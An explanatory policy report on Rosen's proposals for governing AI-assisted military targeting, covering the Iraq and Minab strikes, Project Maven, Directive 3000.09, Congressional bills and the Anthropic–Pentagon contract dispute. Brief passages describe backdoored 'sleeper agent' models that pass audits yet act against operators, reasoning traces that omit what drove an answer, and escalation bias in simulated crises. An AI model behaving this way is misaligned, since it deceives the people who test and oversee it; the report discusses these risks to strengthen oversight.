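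AI could make fault easier to prove in one respect. A military can measure a system's error rate before relying on it, whereas a commander can hardly foresee which analyst will perform badly on a given night. A commander who has seen a bad test result and uses the system anyway has a weaker claim to an honest mistake. Proving fault this way requires somebody to run the tests and keep the results.

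### A death in Iraq

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in Iraq on the night of 2–3 February 2024, when a US strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night, in response to a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for the strikes. The Pentagon has since accepted that it killed one civilian, whom Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies as al-Rawi.

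Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in war, and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error. A military spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 Moore had described.

Rosen had argued that outsiders could not tell when an armed force had used AI. Here the armed force itself said it could not tell, which fits her earlier prediction about officials. A spokesperson's answer does not prove that no record exists, but the military may well not look for one in its usual inquiries. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

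This is a failure of traceability, and labelling is an ordinary remedy for it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs Project Maven, the computer vision programme behind these strikes, and has since created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. An inquiry could follow such labels from the first image to the strike.

It is still unknown whether AI played any part in al-Rawi's death. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like that of western Iraq, but a identification error may not explain his death, because he was a bystander near the car that the missile hit. The software may have identified the car correctly, or had no part in choosing it, and somebody may have failed to notice him. His family received a letter of condolence that did not explain the strike, and his brother says they got no compensation.

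### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two US cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

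The war opened with strikes on about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Airwars found that the first days of bombing covered far more sites than any recent American or Israeli campaign. Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, which had Anthropic's Claude built into it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a narrower role, in which Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

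The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reports that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. But Central Command was using target coordinates based on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a person familiar with the preliminary investigation whom WRTV quotes in *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

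Later reports describe several missed chances to correct the mistake. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the relevant computer systems did not communicate with each other, according to the Los Angeles Times, cited in The Decoder. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officers ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

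Civilian-harm specialists also did not assess the site beforehand. Bloomberg linked their absence partly to staff cuts. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) also describes these cuts. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of basic targeting doctrine. He said that planners often work from outdated images, but that an image is only "the start" of developing a target.

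The most direct evidence about AI comes from Bloomberg's sources in the internal review, whose account EconoTimes summarises. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then included it among its recommended targets. The sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that the software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

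If that account is right, Maven passed on an error that was already in the records. An analyst working from the same records might have proposed the same building, much as the CIA did in Belgrade. AI could still have made the strike more likely, because staff had less time to check the list and more confidence in it, which would support Rosen's argument about speed and trust. CNN's account complicates that argument, since officers who ignored an on-screen warning were not simply deferring to software. Nobody has publicly established whether the school would have been hit without Maven, or what, if anything, Claude contributed to its selection.

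Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision in the Minab strike, which would be consistent with Rosen's doubts about human approval. Some of her other arguments fit the case less well. The reported error was an old label, which anyone can understand without knowing how a neural network works. The Defense Intelligence Agency belongs to the Pentagon, so the gap she sees around civilian intelligence agencies does not explain the strike either. President Trump at first blamed Iran, not a machine.

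The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building, which rules out a stray missile. But someone can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school, and a criminal court would have to decide what the people responsible knew. If officers did ignore warnings that the intelligence was out of date, they would find it harder to claim they made an honest mistake, though a prosecutor would still have to show more than carelessness.

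No such trial is expected. The United States does not belong to the International Criminal Court, and the State Department said that it gives the mission's findings no credibility. An American official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Four months later, the administration had still not directly accepted blame. Investigators have apparently identified the weapon, the faulty data and several missed warnings. The government's unwillingness to accept responsibility for Minab is an obstacle to accountability more than any inability to assign it.

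Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the investigation until after the midterm elections. As of 23 October, it still had no release date. If Maven kept adequate logs, the investigation could settle much of the argument about AI by showing when the school entered the target list, what the software added to the old label, and who examined the recommendation next.

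## What rules does she propose, and would they work?

The Pentagon's inquiry into Minab is limited by the records people kept before the strike. Rosen wants armed forces to keep such records routinely, one of the less demanding rules she has proposed since 2023. Congress is now considering measures similar to hers on records, testing and training. Her proposals to slow targeting have won far less support.

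### Slower approval, quicker strikes

In her 2023 drone essay for Just Security, Rosen proposes extending the Cold War "two-person rule" to all drone operations. The rule required at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone repaired, moved or used nuclear weapons. For drones, it would help with the problem of a lone reviewer who accepts whatever is on the screen. But the nuclear rule guarded against accidents and misuse, which a second person in the room can see. Two people who read the same mistaken recommendation can easily both accept it.

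The benefit of a second reviewer therefore depends on how independent the two are. Suppose again that a system nominates 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and that each reviewer misses half the errors. Either reviewer can veto a strike. If *p* is the share of errors each one misses, and *ρ* measures how far their misses coincide, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), then:

share of errors both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

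Independent reviewers would wrongly approve 25 people, compared with 50 for a single reviewer. Reviewers who make identical mistakes would still approve 50, and those whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 would approve about 38. Two officers looking at the same ranking, confidence level and harm estimate would probably make many of the same mistakes. An army could make their judgments more independent by having one assess the underlying intelligence before seeing the software's recommendation, much as the West Point cadets judged each aircraft before they saw any advice, though that takes time.

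In her Gaza essay for Just Security, Rosen argues that commanders should use AI's speed to introduce "tactical pauses", in which staff review targets more carefully and consider alternatives to a strike. She does not say how long a pause should last or who could waive it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more specific about the legal form. It calls on Congress to set a minimum decision window by statute, but only for autonomous lethal engagements.

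A pause might have saved the school in Minab, a fixed building that staff could have checked against newer images. But it might have achieved nothing, because officers who ignore a warning for expediency could also let a pause pass without checking anything. The rule would work better if it required a particular check, such as reviewing a recent image of the target. It would also need an exception for urgent cases, such as a missile launcher about to fire.

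Rosen also wants drones to strike within seconds or minutes of human approval, not days or months later, and never to choose people from an approved "kill list" by themselves. This is compatible with the pause she proposes, because the pause comes before approval and the short interval comes after it. Staff might spend two days examining the suspected arms depot, and the commander might approve the strike on Tuesday afternoon because the five families upstairs are out. If the families are home by Friday, the approval rests on facts that are no longer true.

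A short interval suits a drone already circling overhead. It works less well for a cruise missile, which can fly for an hour or more, and hardly at all for the first night of a campaign with 1,000 planned targets. In those cases, commanders would need a last check just before launch and, where the weapon allows it, a way to divert it in flight.

### Can AI check AI?

Rosen also proposes regular "AI health audits", in which people use other AI to help test the systems for flaws and bias. Officials would publish a redacted version of the results and brief members of Congress such as the Gang of Eight (the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the intelligence committees). She offers this as a partial answer to poor explainability, since testers can measure how often a system is wrong even if nobody can say why.

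Early tests of Maven suggest how useful the results could be, for example to a commander planning a winter campaign. The system correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

A system that identifies tanks is relatively easy to audit because testers can establish what is in the picture. Auditing one that identifies militants requires finding out who the people killed were. A second AI system cannot establish this if it relies on the same records as the first. It would probably have repeated the error at the Minab school if it had used the database that reportedly listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Rosen and Anderson-Samways have since described another difficulty, "sleeper agents", which are models that someone has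 tampered with so that they behave normally in testing but act against their operators when a trigger appears. Research suggests that such behaviour can survive even adversarial testing, so a model that passes an audit may still have been tampered with.

### What she wants governments to disclose

Writing for Carnegie Council after the 2024 Seoul summit, Rosen proposed several steps that states could take without waiting for a global agreement. They could publish their policies on military AI, including redacted versions of classified rules for intelligence work that supports combat, and compile case studies of responsible use. They could also agree on how international law applies to particular uses of AI and publish their interpretations.

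In The Just Security Podcast's *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024), Rosen gives a practical reason for the last step. Differing interpretations of the law at times impeded joint US-European counterterrorism operations, and she expects the same problem with AI. The other two steps have weaknesses. Governments would choose which cases to publish, and a published policy might not be the one in force. Rosen herself pointed out in 2023 that a president could secretly suspend the US guidance on drone strikes at any time.

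Her twelve questions about Israel's targeting systems are harder to answer with generalities. Grouped by subject, they ask about:

- **Systems and data:** which systems Israel uses, how it developed them, and whether they draw on American or allied intelligence with the allies' knowledge.
- **Errors:** the error rate, whether it varies by type of target or has changed during the war, what safeguards exist against hallucination and corruption, and whether officials can explain and trace the results.
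- **Review:** how many targets the systems generate each day, what percentage the military approves, how long people spend checking them, and how senior the approving officers are.
- **Civilian harm:** whether AI also estimates harm to civilians, how the military tested it, and whether the algorithms reflect lessons from past harm.
- **Aftermath:** how the military reviews its mistakes, and who or what prevents their repetition.

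The IDF's public assurance that analysts examine each target independently includes none of the numbers. Even with complete answers, an approval rate would not show how well officers review targets. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and officers reject 10% of its nominations, they may have caught every error or rejected names at random. An army could find out by planting known false targets in the queue and counting how many its reviewers reject. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags.

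### The memo and Directive 3000.09

Rosen's most detailed proposals are in her 2026 memo with Anderson-Samways. It starts from the fact that Directive 3000.09 does not address decision support. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* likewise reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

The memo first recommends extending the directive to decision support. The Pentagon would name one accountable person in the chain of command for every engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of targeting. The Pentagon would also keep logs and conduct mandatory legal reviews of the software as a "means or method of warfare", which would remove the doubt about whether such reviews apply to it.

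Naming one person would make it harder for everyone to blame someone else. That person could also become a scapegoat, unless they have the time and authority to reject a target. Review at every stage would take up some of the labour that the software saves, which is largely why armed forces want it, and the memo does not estimate how much of that saving would remain.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to preserve "reasoning traces", the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Experiments have shown that this text can leave out what influenced the answer, so a trace might mislead an investigator. They address this in a separate recommendation on procurement. The Pentagon would buy systems that resist manipulation and follow their commanders' intent, and it could require "faithful" traces and disclosure of the limits of each system's interpretability.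 Nobody yet knows how to guarantee a faithful trace, but a plain log of inputs, recommendations and approvals would still be useful.

The memo also recommends spending more on testing and security. An enemy could corrupt training data or feed a system false sensor readings. Even without sabotage, a system could learn the wrong lesson, for example by favouring minor targets because they are easy to confirm. In simulated nuclear crises, large language models showed a marked bias towards escalation when time was short. The memo calls for tests under similar time pressure in realistic simulations, without waiting for the standard assessment framework that Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act. Finally, it recommends training operators, commanders and technical staff to understand how these systems fail. The technical failures were observed in experiments, and the memo says only that they "could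 plausibly" affect military systems.

The directive is now due for revision, though not for the reasons the memo gives. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) discussed what it should contain. No finished version appears to be public.

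A new directive may leave the gap open. The summary of the order in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes it as a way to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, and does not mention decision support. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worries that existing safeguards could weaken too. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

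### What civilian protection would require of an AI tool

Civilian harm mitigation means the policies and staff that help armed forces prevent, investigate and learn from harm to civilians. Rosen mostly asks questions about it, such as how an army has tested software that predicts civilian harm. Other writers have come closer to proposing a standard.

*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* proposes judging a targeting tool partly by how well it recognises civilians, protected buildings and the ordinary patterns of civilian life. A tool that was excellent at finding Revolutionary Guard bases could still fail that test if it missed the school next door. In Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, a former member of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence wants the Pentagon to go beyond testing and build AI specifically to protect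 civilians. Such tools could keep no-strike lists up to date, or predict the harm to a hospital if a strike cut off its electricity. They would need far better data on civilians than armed forces now collect.

The United States had a programme that could have developed such standards. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be finished by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025, but had fully completed none by the deadline.

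Some of the delay predated the Trump administration. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified staff, and the steering committee did not assign lead offices until December 2024. But in February 2025 senior officials proposed major changes to the programme, and the department then stopped funding a database of civilian harm and lost or reassigned many of the specialists. As of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals. The inspector general warned that the department may fail to comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected the inspector general's recommendation to develop a plan to ensure compliance, and it remains unresolved.

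Turse reports that the Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and Central Command's civilian harm team from ten to one. The center also developed a prototype AI assistant, which reportedly cut the time for civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. That figure does not show whether the assessments were right, and Rosen's worry about hurried target lists applies equally to hurried estimates of harm. In May, Admiral Cooper said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions used in Iran. With so few investigations, an auditor would have little evidence to check the software against.

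### What Congress may require

Congress could close the gap in Directive 3000.09 through the annual defence bill. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version that largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Both versions overlap considerably with the memo.

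| Proposal in the memo or essays | House version | Senate committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for decision support | Pentagon must extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on force | Covers military AI used in targeting |
| Human accountability | Updated directive must address human responsibility | Regulations must preserve an accountable human chain of command |
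| Records | Updated directive must address auditability and traceability | Systems must keep records of target selection data and logic |
| Testing | Updated directive must address testing | Tests in realistic operational conditions |
| Training | Updated directive must address training | Staff must learn to question and override AI outputs |
| Time for review | No rule | No rule |

The Senate text suits weapons better than decision-support software. It requires "ultimate human responsibility", which it defines partly as the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate a system's use of force. Software that ranks targets never uses force, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name can always decline to strike, so this part of the definition does little to prevent cursory review. The text also requires commanders to understand the operational context, which might require more careful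 review, but it sets no minimum for the time spent or the evidence considered.

Critics have raised a similar objection to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Senate text takes from Directive 3000.09. One told Responsible Statecraft that a separate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin created a "loophole" by using the phrase without defining it. Slotkin's bill does contain one concrete benchmark. To waive its ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without such judgment, the defence secretary would have to show that the system's error rate was no higher than a trained human operator's. The committee kept the ban but dropped the waiver and its benchmark.

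The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). As of 15 October, the Senate version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators from the two chambers must still agree on a single text, which usually goes to a vote in December or January, and they could drop any of these measures.

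### Policy or binding law?

Internationally, Rosen thinks rules of engagement, codes of conduct and political declarations can achieve more than new treaties. In her War on the Rocks article, she describes the prospects for a treaty or ban as slim, because states do not want to give up useful technology or reveal how they use it. Several states and the International Committee of the Red Cross want a binding ban on weapons that lack meaningful human control or are too complex to understand. Such a treaty would probably not cover decision-support systems, but it would be harder for one government to abandon than the measures Rosen prefers.

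Her preference is hard to reconcile with her 2023 essay, where she wrote that policy guidance is no substitute for the protections of law. Later events support the earlier view. On the podcast in September 2024, she looked forward to a Biden administration memorandum on AI in national security. Biden signed it the next month, and NSPM-11 rescinded it less than two years later, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. A statute would at least bind the next president, and it would not need Russia's or China's consent.

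Rosen also relays a harder objection from Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London. He argued that if AI gives an adversary a decisive advantage, the most responsible course may be not to regulate beyond what the law already requires. Rosen poses this as an open question. It is a serious objection to long pauses, which could make an army lose a battle, but a much weaker one to testing and record-keeping, since a commander gains nothing from software that cannot recognise a tank in snow. American military officials told the inspector general that cutting civilian harm staff had increased the risk to their own missions.

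Diplomacy has so far produced only voluntary commitments. Rosen called the principles in the Seoul blueprint "quite banal", yet about 30 of the governments present declined to endorse them. China declined, although it had endorsed the previous summit's statement in The Hague. Russia and Israel did not endorse them either. Chinese representatives privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza, and Rosen took this as a sign that states may share worries even when they will not sign a text.

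She wants the United States to press allies, especially Israel, to join its Political Declaration. She also wants the declaration to cover intelligence agencies. She suggests that NATO members share their methods of legal review, and that governments build confidence with China around shared interests in stability. The United States has since become less likely to lead such efforts. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the summit's declaration, and the United States and China both declined. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) reports that talks at the United Nations have meanwhile added another forum.

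### The Anthropic dispute

With no public rules in place, Anthropic tried to set some by contract. The Pentagon accepted the company's restrictions on the use of its models when it awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two bans, and on 4 March the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk. In her comment for Oxford, Rosen notes that officials had previously applied the law behind that designation to vendors linked to adversaries, such as Huawei, and that the Pentagon could simply have ended the contract.

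The Pentagon is moving quickly because it considers delay a greater danger than fielding AI that does not perfectly follow its users' intentions, according to its January strategy, which Rosen quotes. Its position can also be defended on democratic grounds, because voters never gave suppliers the power to restrict military operations. NSPM-11 later directed that contracts prevent vendors from disabling critical systems without federal approval.

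Rosen partly agrees, writing that contracts "are not a substitute for governance frameworks", but she disagrees about what should replace them. If the law leaves gaps, a clause allowing "any lawful use" permits whatever falls into them. She finds the same fault in the rival agreement with OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's clause and reportedly negotiated its own safeguards privately and without congressional oversight. Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, is harsher about the companies, arguing that their red lines set a "remarkably low bar" and draw attention away from the targeting tools they are helping to build.

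A federal judge temporarily blocked the designation, according to Hoodline's *Trump Fast Tracks Military AI, Vows It Will Not Trample Rights* (2026). MeriTalk reported that two court cases between the company and the Pentagon were still ongoing in June. A ruling on how the government may treat a supplier is unlikely to settle how carefully an officer must check a target proposed by the supplier's software.
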